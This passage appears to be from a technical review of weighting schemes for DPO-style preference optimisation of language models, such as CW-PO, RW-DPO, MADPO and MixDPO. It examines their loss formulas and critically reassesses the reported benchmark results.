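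### Robust DPO: one flip rate for every pair

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that every label has the same known probability ε of being the wrong way round. Write ℓ(z) for the plain loss −log σ(z). The robust loss is

( (1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z) ) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. A correct label gives the expression above. A flipped label changes the sign of z, so the numerator becomes (1 − ε) · ℓ(−z) − ε · ℓ(z). Averaging the two cases with probabilities 1 − ε and ε cancels the ℓ(−z) terms and leaves (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(z). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(z), the loss on the correct label.

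With ε = 0.1, the gradient factor is 1.11 at z = −4 and 0.14 at z = 4, compared with 0.98 and 0.02 under plain DPO. A pair that the model ranks wrong by a wide margin therefore has about 8 times the influence of one it ranks right by the same margin, instead of 55 times. But any two pairs with the same z get the same factor, even if one label came from a careful expert and the other from an accidental click.

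### CW-PO: confidence from a small annotator model

Confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO), the method of Afzali and colleagues, estimates p separately for each pair. It works as follows:

1. Take a small language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Train it with the ordinary reward-model loss on part of the human-labelled data, usually 30%.
2. Use it to score both responses in each remaining pair. Ignore any human label and call the higher-scoring response "chosen".
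3. Give the pair the weight C = 2(σ(score gap) − 0.5).
4. Train a larger model on the relabelled pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by C.

| Score gap | σ(gap) | Weight C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Here σ(gap) is the annotator model's estimate of p, so C equals 2p − 1. The weight levels off as the gap grows, so doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the weight by only 10%.

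The score gap is also an external margin, so CW-PO gives high weights to the pairs that the decisive-wins view would favour. A good result for CW-PO therefore supports both views. Its weight differs in having a ceiling, since a weight based on preference strength would keep rising with the size of the win.

Afzali and colleagues used annotator models from the OPT family (125 million parameters) and the Qwen family (500 million). They compared three ways of labelling the same 70% of the data: the original human labels, the unweighted weak labels of an earlier method by Tao and Li, and CW-PO. They measured the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the final model's answer above the starting model's. The table averages this share over the datasets HH-RLHF, TL;DR (Reddit summaries) and UltraFeedback (AI-rated responses). IPO is a variant of DPO that pulls the difference between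 the log-ratios towards a fixed value.

| Model and loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT 13B, robust DPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 14B, robust DPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

CW-PO beat unweighted weak labels by 3.4 points on average and human labels by 3.3. (The paper's headline gain of 5.2% is relative.) With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat unweighted weak labels by 4.6 points. CW-PO also had a higher average than human labels on the whole dataset, including the 30% used to train the annotator model. It averaged 68.8 against 66.4 on a small OPT model and 70.6 against 65.1 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although on the full HH-RLHF data the OPT model did 2 points better with human labels.

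### How much of the gain comes from the weights

In the comparison with unweighted weak labels, the two methods differ in their annotators as well as in weighting. Tao and Li's method trains its annotator model with DPO, and on HH-RLHF the resulting labels matched the human ones only about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for the CW-PO annotators. Some of the 3.4-point gain may therefore come from better labels rather than from weighting.

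The 52% figure also raises doubts about the measure. Labels only slightly more accurate than chance gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model a score of 81.4 on HH-RLHF, above the 78.8 it reached with human labels. Either the supposedly wrong labels were useful in some systematic way, or the score hardly depends on whether the labels are right.

One reason could be that each condition has its own starting point. Before preference training, Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the responses labelled "chosen", so the human-label model started from the human choices and the others from the weak annotators' choices. A better starting model is harder to beat. The paper makes this point about large models, but it applies equally to models that started from better labels. Comparing the trained models' answers directly avoids this problem, although it still relies on a reward model as the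 judge. On each of four datasets, the reward model preferred the answers of a Qwen model trained with CW-PO to those of one trained on human labels for more than half of the prompts.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from runs that keep the annotator model fixed. Replacing C with σ(gap), which gives even doubtful pairs a weight of at least 0.5, lowered the average score on HH-RLHF and its two subsets from 72.7 to 69.4. Using the gap itself as the weight, capped at 1, gave 68.4. Pairs with large gaps also seem to be more useful, since keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs beat using all of them without weights, by 70.0 to 66.7 on a small OPT model and 66.9 to 60.8 on Qwen.

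It is much less clear whether weighting beats filtering. Afzali and colleagues report an average of 72.3 for CW-PO, 68.5 for the most confident 30% and 67.5 for the most confident 40%. They add that the best cutoff varies between datasets, which favours a method that doesn't need one. However, the scores appear to come from different sets of runs. The filtered scores reappear in a table where human labels on HH-RLHF score 64.4 for OPT and 61.8 for Qwen, while the CW-PO scores are in a table where human labels score 71.5 and 71.1. Relative to human labels in the same table, filtering to 30% gains 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while CW-PO loses 1.6 for OPT and gains 4.1 for Qwen, which could reverse the paper's conclusion.

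Every result is from a single training run. When the team split the test prompts into three parts, scores for the same model typically varied by 2 to 4 points, about as much as the average gain. Afzali and colleagues also report that gains shrink as the trained model grows. On HH-RLHF, CW-PO beat unweighted weak labels by 7.5 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, by 10.0 at 3 billion and by 3.2 at 7 billion, but trailed them by 0.8 points at 14 billion. The OPT models showed no such decline on that dataset.

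### Are the weights calibrated?

Afzali and colleagues call C a "well-calibrated confidence score bounded between 0 and 1", but they show only that it is bounded. Calibration would mean that the annotator model chooses correctly on 95% of the pairs to which it gives p = 0.95. They had human labels for the pairs they relabelled and could have checked this by grouping pairs with similar p, but they report no such test.

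There are reasons to expect the Qwen annotator to be overconfident. It agreed with the human labels on 63.2% of HH-RLHF pairs, so if it were calibrated against those labels, its average weight would be about 0.26. But it trained on each of its training pairs five times with the same label, which pushes p towards 1. One of the paper's examples has a weight of 0.9999, or a p of 99.995%, even though the human annotator chose the other response. The prompt in that example is about getting away with not paying taxes, and both responses are fragments about where to download something.

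Human labels are an imperfect standard for such a test because some of them are wrong too. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen annotator agreed with them only about 3 percentage points more often than a 0.5-billion-parameter one, which may mean that many of the labels are close to arbitrary.

Poor calibration matters more for weighting than for filtering. If every score gap doubled, a filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels would keep the same pairs, but the weight of a pair with a gap of 1 would rise from 0.46 to 0.76. A simple correction would be to divide all gaps by a constant fitted on held-out human labels.

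Calibration on ordinary data would not protect against errors that the annotator model has learned. Afzali and colleagues trained the annotator on data that included pairs with a harmful response marked as chosen. As the share of these pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the CW-PO score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3 to 65.1. The unweighted method's score fell further, from 70.1 to 62.2, so weighting reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

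### Reliability-weighted DPO: doubt from the model in training

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do without an annotator model. Their method, RW-DPO, keeps the recorded labels and becomes suspicious when the model in training strongly contradicts one. Each pair has a reliability w between 0 and 1, and the probability of its recorded label is

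w · σ(z) + (1 − w) · σ(−z)

With w = 1 this is plain DPO. With w = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and with w = 0 its label is in effect reversed. While z is small, a pair has 2w − 1 times its normal influence, and CW-PO uses this same expression as its weight.

Without a constraint, w would drop to 0 for every pair the model ranks wrongly, and all the model's mistakes would be treated as labelling errors. A penalty on −log w prevents this. It is zero at w = 1, rises as w falls and then levels off, so very strong evidence can still reverse a label.

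Training begins with plain DPO, because the implicit margins mean nothing until the model has learned something. After that, each batch goes through three steps:

1. Divide each pair's implicit margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins.
2. Keep w = 1 unless the result is below −c, where c is a cutoff that the developer chooses. Below the cutoff, lower w further the stronger the contradiction.
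3. Update the model, using the original undivided margins in the loss.

In the language-model experiment, c was 0.85. With the paper's settings, the update rule gives a w of about 0.90 for a margin one standard deviation below zero, 0.64 at two and 0.57 at three. These pairs start with about 80%, 27% and 15% of their normal influence. With these settings w cannot fall below 0.54, so the method never reverses a label.

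The division in the first step is essential because margins grow during training. A fixed cutoff on raw margins would flag more and more pairs. Down-weighting those pairs makes the remaining margins grow faster, so the cutoff would then flag even more. With standardised margins, doubling every margin leaves every weight unchanged.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels when each pair has only one label. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even if we knew the true reward difference d, our best guess about whether the label was flipped would be wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for d = 1 and 5% for d = 3. On a close pair, we can't tell a mistaken label from a genuine minority preference. Finding every flip in 20,000 pairs would take reward differences of about 10. In practice, a method that relies on contradiction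 can find wrong labels only where the win is large, even though its principle applies to wins of any size.

### Do the gains come from finding wrong labels?

Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on unflipped labels. A score of 50 means the reward model judged them equally good, and each score is an average over three runs. PLC-DPO, a rival method from 2026, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label.

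| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO do far better than robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. When trained on noisy labels, both also beat plain DPO trained on the original labels.

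The details suggest that finding wrong labels is not the main reason these methods beat plain DPO. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at the 10% flip rate three quarters of the pairs it flagged still had their original labels. PLC-DPO was no more likely to correct a flipped pair than an unflipped one, yet it scored just as well. Both methods also beat plain DPO without any flipped labels. UltraFeedback's own errors could explain some of that gain, but both methods ranked held-out pairs less accurately than plain DPO did, which we would not expect from a model that had learned from cleaner labels.

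Faster learning is another possible explanation. After one pass over the unflipped data, RW-DPO (with a lower cutoff) scored 48.8 and plain DPO scored 37.8. Plain DPO needed a second pass to reach 50. Contradicted pairs slow the model's learning, so giving them less weight lets the model change more in the same training time. The experiment does not show how plain DPO would do with more training or a higher learning rate.

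Simulations by Luo and colleagues, using a simple linear model with known true preferences, support the same conclusion. When labels were flipped at random, the main effect on plain DPO was to make its estimated preferences too weak. RW-DPO cut the relative error of the estimates from 0.632 to 0.381, but it barely reduced the error in their direction (from 0.383 to 0.378 radians), and direction determines how the model ranks responses.

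Label flips tied to an irrelevant feature can turn the preferences in the wrong direction, and in that case RW-DPO lowered the direction error only from 0.591 to 0.566. It did best when the flips affected only clear-cut pairs, catching 95% of the flips while flagging under 1% of the correct labels, as we would expect from the detection limit.

### Learning the weights

CW-PO and RW-DPO both use weighting rules fixed in advance. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) instead train a small neural network to choose the weights. The network takes as input the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards (the implicit margin z) and the sum of those rewards. It outputs two numbers, a and b, and the pair's weight is σ(a·z + b). Initially, a is 1 and b is 0.

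The network needs some signal of which weights are good. Earlier methods of this kind used a small set of trusted labels. Qu and colleagues test instead whether the language model's preferences survive a change of wording. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back, leave the two responses alone, and treat the model's own preference under the original prompt as the correct answer if its probability is at least 60%. The weighting network then learns as follows:

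1. Make a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. Measure how well its preferences on the translated prompts match those on the originals.
3. Find out which training pairs help. The method nudges the model's parameters slightly in both directions along the gradient of this mismatch and compares each pair's loss at the two points.
4. Adjust the network to give helpful pairs more weight, then make the real update.

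Consistency is a weak proxy for correctness, since a model that always prefers the longer response would pass the test. Qu and colleagues found that the confident preferences agreed with the original labels 83% of the time on TL;DR and 76% of the time on HH-RLHF. However, they used a model trained on unflipped labels, and a model trained on noisy labels will probably agree less often.

They trained Llama 2 7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped at random, and GPT-5.1 compared its answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same data. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The fixed weight is σ(z), which is also the network's initial weight.

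| Dataset and flip rate | Robust DPO | Fixed weight σ(z) | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 32.9 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 41.4 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 41.1 | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 25.3 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 32.5 | 49.4 | 60.8 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 22.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

The learned weights beat robust DPO in all six settings. They beat the fixed weight by more than 10 points in two settings and were within 4 points of it in the other four. These results are promising, but the evidence is limited because each setting had only one run. The experiment also had no run without added flips, so it doesn't show whether the method would help or harm on ordinary data.

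The fixed weight does well for such a simple rule. It changes the gradient factor from σ(−z) to σ(z) · σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.02 at both z = 4 and z = −4. Plain DPO gives a pair at z = −4 a factor of 0.98. The rule therefore gives almost no weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, including any that are correctly labelled but hard to learn.

The learned weights separated good labels from bad, but less well as the noise grew. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

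### WPO: weighting by the responses

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), a method from 2024, also multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. As Afzali and colleagues describe it, the weight depends on how probable the pair's responses are under the current model, with the aim of making training on other models' responses more like training on the model's own. The weight doesn't depend on the label, so a mislabelled pair still gets a high weight if both its responses are likely.

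Confidence weights may conflict with WPO's weights, which favour the pairs most like the model's own writing. Afzali and colleagues also tried CW-PO in an online setting, where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote new responses during training and the small annotator model labelled them. On HH-RLHF, the score was 55.1 with confidence weights and 56.3 without. A dedicated reward model of about the same size as the annotator raised the score to 85.3. The team attributes the failure to the annotator's training data, which did not resemble the new responses. A CW-PO annotator's confidence may therefore be least reliable on the pairs that WPO favours.

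## The case for giving close pairs more weight

Weighting by the size of the win or by confidence favours pairs with an obvious winner. A third group of researchers argues that these pairs teach a model the least. A language model probably ranks the two oxygen lists correctly before preference training begins, so more training on them mainly makes it overconfident. The photosynthesis pair, where both answers are correct, may contain a distinction the model hasn't learned yet.

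### How much one comparison can teach

The statistical basis for this view is Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison between responses with a true reward difference of d carries information

I(d) = p(1 − p), where p = σ(d)

The information each label gives about d is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Estimating d with a standard error of 0.2 would take 100 labels on the evenly matched pair and about 526 on the lopsided one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

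However, Fisher information measures how much a label helps to estimate the size of the difference between two responses, not how much it helps to identify the better one. If judges split 60 to 40, it takes about 100 labels for the estimated difference to be two standard errors from zero, compared with about 10 if they split 95 to 5. A single label on a close pair therefore helps to estimate the difference but is weak evidence about which response is better.

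A close pair is informative only if the two responses also differ in content. In *Reviving The Classics*, the reward is a linear function of a response's features, and the information from one comparison is p(1 − p) multiplied by v·vᵀ, where v is the difference between the two feature vectors. The identical "You're welcome." responses in HH-RLHF have p = 0.5 but v = 0, so their label carries no information. The most informative pairs have quite different responses of similar quality.

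Annotators may also pay less attention when a choice is hard. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a label as η + b·d, where b measures attention and η is the annotator's default tendency. The information about d is then b² · p(1 − p). If attention on an evenly matched pair halves, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, not much more than a fully attentive annotator provides on a pair with p = 0.95. The labels alone determine only the sum η + b·d, so a careless annotator and a small difference in quality can produce the same labels.

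### Choosing pairs to label and weighting labelled pairs

This argument is mainly about which pairs to send to annotators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two simple, opposing selection rules. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs whose winner the reward model predicts with the least confidence. Maximum difference sampling picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, assuming their labels are more reliable. A third approach chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which favours pairs that are uncertain and differ from one another.

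The argument no longer supports extra weight for close pairs once the pairs have been labelled. The second derivative of the plain loss −log σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which equals the Fisher information. The plain loss therefore already accounts for the fact that labels on close pairs are more informative about the reward difference, and extra weight would count this advantage twice. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and there is plenty of data, no reweighting gives more precise estimates.

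Weighting is therefore justified only if these ideal conditions fail in some way. The failure usually cited is overfitting, since most datasets have only one label per pair.

### IPO: a limit on certain wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace DPO's overfitting to its use of log-odds. If every judge prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry reward difference is infinite, and the best model under the DPO objective never produces the other response, however large the penalty β for moving away from the reference model. This can happen even when only 80% of judges would prefer the response, because a pair with one label always looks unanimous.

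Small gains in probability near certainty also count heavily in log-odds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 95% to 96.6% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning instead of its log-odds, with the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let D be the difference between the two log-ratios, so that z = β · D. The loss on one pair is

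( D − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at D = 5, or z = 0.5. Unlike the target margins described earlier, this is a value to match. If D goes past 5, the loss rises, so training pushes D back down.

When similar pairs carry conflicting labels, the z that minimises the average loss depends on the share p of labels that favour the first response. It is z = p − ½ for IPO and z = log(p/(1 − p)) for DPO.

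| Share of labels for the first response | Best z under DPO | Best z under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

IPO shrinks the separation for every pair, but most for decisive pairs. DPO separates the 95% pair about seven times as widely as the 60% pair, while IPO separates it only 4.5 times as widely. IPO therefore gives close pairs relatively more emphasis.

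The fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1/(2β), a model that meets the target exactly will still assign the rejected response a higher probability. With β = 0.1 and two responses of 200 tokens, an average difference of more than 0.025 per token is enough.

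### β-DPO: a different β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, looked for a way to treat close and clear pairs differently. They used HH-RLHF as their "low gap" dataset and made a "high gap" version by replacing each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They then trained a smaller Pythia model on each dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's chosen responses. On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from about 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%, according to figures quoted in *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

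Wu and colleagues concluded that β should be low for close pairs, letting the model move further from its reference, and high for clear pairs. But the high-gap dataset also differed from the other in that every rejected response came from the same model. The trained model could therefore learn to avoid that model's style instead of learning what makes an answer good, and a low β would let it go further in avoiding that style.

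Their method, β-DPO, sets β for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · ( 1 + α · (average implicit margin in the batch − M₀) )

Here M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, sampled at random so that pairs with an implicit margin near the average are more likely to be kept. Adding the method to DPO or SimPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval by 1.7 to 2.9 points for two models.

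β-DPO uses one β for all pairs in a batch, so it can't give a close pair more influence than a clear pair in the same batch. Wu and colleagues also tried a separate β for each pair. On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, this gave a win rate of 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for one β per batch. They attribute the low win rate to outliers. The formula may also have contributed, because β becomes negative for any pair whose implicit margin is more than 1/α below M₀, and a negative β trains the model to prefer the rejected response.

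Another experiment by Wu and colleagues counts against the view that close pairs are the most valuable. They compared several ways of dropping 20% of each batch, and dropping the pairs with the largest gradients worked best. These pairs have the smallest or most negative implicit margins, and Wu and colleagues describe them as especially prone to flipped labels.

### AMaPO and ξ-DPO: more effort where the model is behind

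Two later methods return to adjusting each pair separately, and both define closeness by the model's own scores. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that existing losses waste effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and do too little for those it ranks wrongly. They start from SimPO and replace its constant target margin with one that depends on the pair. Let r be the pair's score difference, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of r in the batch. The target is

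β · exp(g) if g > 0, and 0 otherwise, where g = μ · (μ − r) / s

With μ = 1, s = 1 and β = 3, a pair with r = −1 has a target of about 22 and a gradient factor of almost 1. At r = 0.9 the target is 3.3 and the factor is 0.92, while at r = 1.1 the target is 0 and the factor is 0.25. The factor therefore drops sharply at the batch average, and pairs below it get nearly the largest possible factor even if the model already ranks them correctly. If μ is negative, as it may be early in training, the pairs above average get the targets instead.

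AMaPO, which gives larger targets to pairs the model separates less, had length-controlled win rates 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's in four settings. It also ranked pairs slightly more accurately on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses. But γ-PO, which gives larger targets to pairs the model already separates widely, also beat SimPO on every model tested. The gains alone therefore do not show which pairs should have larger targets.

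The ablations are also inconclusive. When Deng and colleagues stopped setting the target to zero for pairs above the average, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3% on a base Llama 3 model but rose from 46.1% to 48.6% on the instruction-tuned version. On the instruction-tuned model, three of the four simplified versions beat the full method on this measure.

ξ-DPO, the method of Fan and colleagues, instead nearly stops training on a pair once the model has separated it widely enough. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method computes the ratio

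m = (a⁺ − a⁻) / |a⁺ + a⁻|

which always lies between −1 and 1, and its loss is the square of the distance from m up to a fixed target ξ. For pairs already past the target, a function called LeakyReLU makes the loss and its gradient close to zero. Take ξ = 0.35, the value used for one Llama 3 dataset. With average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2, m is 0.2, so the distance is 0.15. If the model ranked the two responses the other way round, m would be −0.2 and the distance 0.55, which makes the gradient 3.7 times as large. At −0.6 and −1.4, m is 0.4, and the pair has almost no influence.

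Fan and colleagues set ξ at the 95th or 99.9th percentile of m before training, so the cutoff affects at most 5% of the pairs at first and more as training proceeds. The method's length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's on four model and dataset combinations. When they removed LeakyReLU, the loss pulled widely separated pairs back towards the target, as IPO does, and the win rate on one combination fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. This shows that shrinking large separations is harmful, but not that ignoring clear pairs is better than continuing to push them further apart.

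The same paper gives a reason to avoid large targets for close pairs, whose responses often share much of their wording. With SimPO, raising the target γ from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2% on the low-gap data but made almost no difference on the high-gap data. However, β was 2 on the low-gap data and 10 on the high-gap data, so a target of 6 required the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as probable as the rejected one's in the first case, but only 1.8 times in the second.

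### MADPO: weights from a reward model

Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) makes the most explicit attempt to strengthen close pairs. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, measures closeness by an external margin. The method has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs.
2. Compute the external margin h of each pair. It is positive if the reward model agrees with the recorded label and negative if it disputes it.
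3. Train the language model with the DPO loss, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight w(h).

The weight depends on a coefficient c:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / ( 1 + k · exp(λ(|h| − τ)) ), where k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)

w(h) = σ(c · h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and w(h) = 1 otherwise

The threshold τ separates close pairs from clear ones. The coefficient c falls from near c_max for the closest pairs to near c_min for the clearest, and equals 1 at the threshold. λ sets how sharply c falls. Since c_max is above 1 and c_min is below 1, Rho describes the method as amplifying close pairs and damping clear ones.

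The weights themselves look rather different. Suppose c stays at 4 for all the margins below.

| Size of external margin | Weight if the reward model supports the label | Weight if it disputes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.003 |

With c = 4, no pair has a weight above about 1.42. But two equally close pairs with an external margin of 1 can differ in weight by a factor of 20, depending only on whether the reward model agrees with the annotator.

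### Amplifying close pairs or discounting disputed labels?

If the reward model is correct and the Bradley-Terry model holds, a share σ(h) of the labels favour the response that the reward model scores higher by h, and a share σ(−h) favour the other. Below the threshold, the average weight is

σ(h) · w(h) + σ(−h) · w(−h) = σ(c·h) + σ(−c·h) = 1

So close pairs have the same total weight as under plain DPO, and MADPO only moves weight from disputed labels to supported ones. In practice, their average weight may be somewhat above 1, because the reward model, which Rho trained on the same pairs, will have memorised some of their labels.

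The effect on what the language model learns is still large. Minimising the weighted loss gives

best z = h + log w(h) − log w(−h)

For h = 1 and c = 4, this is 1 + 0.30 + 2.70 = 4, which matches Rho's result that the best z is c · h. The low weight on disputed labels accounts for 2.70 of the total increase of 3, or about 90%. Amplification alone would raise the best z only from 1 to 1.30.

MADPO therefore has much in common with the label-noise methods, even though its stated motive is different. Its target is more extreme than the preferences in the data. When judges split 60 to 40 on a pair, h = 0.41, and with c = 4 the language model learns to treat the split as 83 to 17. This helps if the minority labels are mistakes, but it exaggerates the majority's view if they reflect real differences in taste.

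### What happens above the threshold

Rho states that the best z is c · h for every pair, but the proof covers only pairs below the threshold. Above it, the rule w = 1 for strongly disputed labels changes the result. Since log w(−h) is then 0,

best z = h + log w(h)

With τ = 7, h = 8 and c = 0.5, the stated optimum is 4, but the actual optimum is 7.98 because the weight of a supported label is σ(4)/σ(8) = 0.98. Even with c = 0, the actual optimum is 7.31. The weight never falls below ½, so the damping can reduce the best z by at most log 2, or 0.69. A second result, that the optimum rises with c, still holds above the threshold, but c has little effect there.

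The cap does prevent very large weights. Without it, a label that the reward model disputed by 8 would have a weight of σ(−4)/σ(−8), or about 54. Rho tested the cap by flipping the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large external margins, and turning off the usual limits on gradient size. The uncapped version's gradients grew by orders of magnitude, while the capped version's stayed close to plain DPO's.

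But the cap also means that with c_max = 4 and τ = 7, a label disputed by 1 has a weight of about 0.07, while one disputed by 8 has full weight. This is odd because the second label is much more likely to be wrong if the reward model is reliable.

Rho also proves a bound on how much error in the loss can result from errors in the reward model, but the bound contains a constant that grows with the range of reward scores. If two scores differ by 7, at least one is 3.5 or more from zero, which makes the constant about 1.2 million. That part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the dataset's size, so the 97,712 pairs in Rho's experiment reduce it by a factor of 313. The bound is therefore too loose to be very informative about an actual training run.

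### The summarisation experiment

Rho tested MADPO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the TL;DR pairs for which annotators had recorded their confidence. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts twice, with the order swapped, and a summary won only if Gemini chose it both times. The score is the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and its standard error is at most about 3 points.

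Across five sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, MADPO's net win rate was 65% to 68% against IPO, 31% to 35% against plain DPO, and 2% to 11% against β-DPO. The smallest lead over β-DPO could be noise. The ablation compared each version with the model before preference training.

| Version | Net win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 42.0% to 44.9% |
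| Damping of clear pairs only | 48.3% to 52.4% |
| Amplification of close pairs only | 80.0% to 83.0% |

Rho concludes that learning aggressively from close pairs matters most. In its results, the weights below the threshold do produce nearly all of the gain. But the "amplification only" version also discounts disputed labels, and that discount accounts for most of the change in the best z. Testing a version that discounts disputed labels but keeps supported ones at weight 1 would show how much the amplification adds.

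Adding the damping to the amplification made little difference at most temperatures. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, the full method had a net win rate of 5.2% over the version without damping, which is less than two standard errors.

β may also explain part of the advantage over DPO. At the optimum, the log-ratio difference is c · h/β, so MADPO with c = 4 aims for the same separation on close pairs as plain DPO with a quarter of the β. Rho tuned β over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, a range that doesn't include a quarter of its smallest value. With β fixed at 0.1 and greedy decoding, MADPO's net win rate against the base model was only about 39% to 59%, depending on c_max and τ. The figures above 80% therefore probably needed a lower β as well as the weights. Rho also cautions that all the results come from one model family and one task.

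### MixDPO: close pairs without the comparison

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that close pairs are useful, but not as preference pairs. They measure closeness by an external margin, the difference between the AI ratings that UltraFeedback gives the two responses. This difference is below 1 in about half of the dataset's pairs. They divided the dataset into three groups by margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained a Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. Win rates were highest for the model trained on the pairs with the largest margins and lowest for the one trained on those with the smallest.

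Their explanation is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. They suggest that small differences between similar responses produce unstable gradients and make displacement more likely.

Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with a margin of at least 0.5, starting with the largest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 7,387 pairs. This stage raises the probability of the chosen response without using the rejected one, so it can't cause the same displacement.

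On the Llama 3 base model, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. On Mistral, the rates were 7.7% for MixDPO and 5.1% for DPO. These figures are low partly because the base models are weak. But on Arena Hard, MixDPO scored lower than DPO on Llama 3 (16.6 against 20.4) and nearly the same on Mistral, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement on all three of its benchmarks is wrong.

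The gain also depends heavily on which pairs go into the second stage. The table gives length-controlled win rates on Llama 3.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 9.4% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on pairs with rating differences below 0.5 | 14.4% |
| Same, but below 1 | 6.5% |
| Same, but below 1.5 | 3.8% |
| MixDPO, with closeness measured by a reward model | 7.1% |
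| MixDPO, with the closest 10% swapped with the next closest 10% | 8.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all chosen responses | 0.3% |

Only one version beats plain DPO. Pang and colleagues present the swap as a test of robustness to noisy ratings and note that the result is comparable with the baselines. But the swap also removes the whole advantage over DPO, even though the swapped pairs still have fairly small margins. If close pairs were generally better suited to supervised fine-tuning, the exact choice of pairs should matter less.

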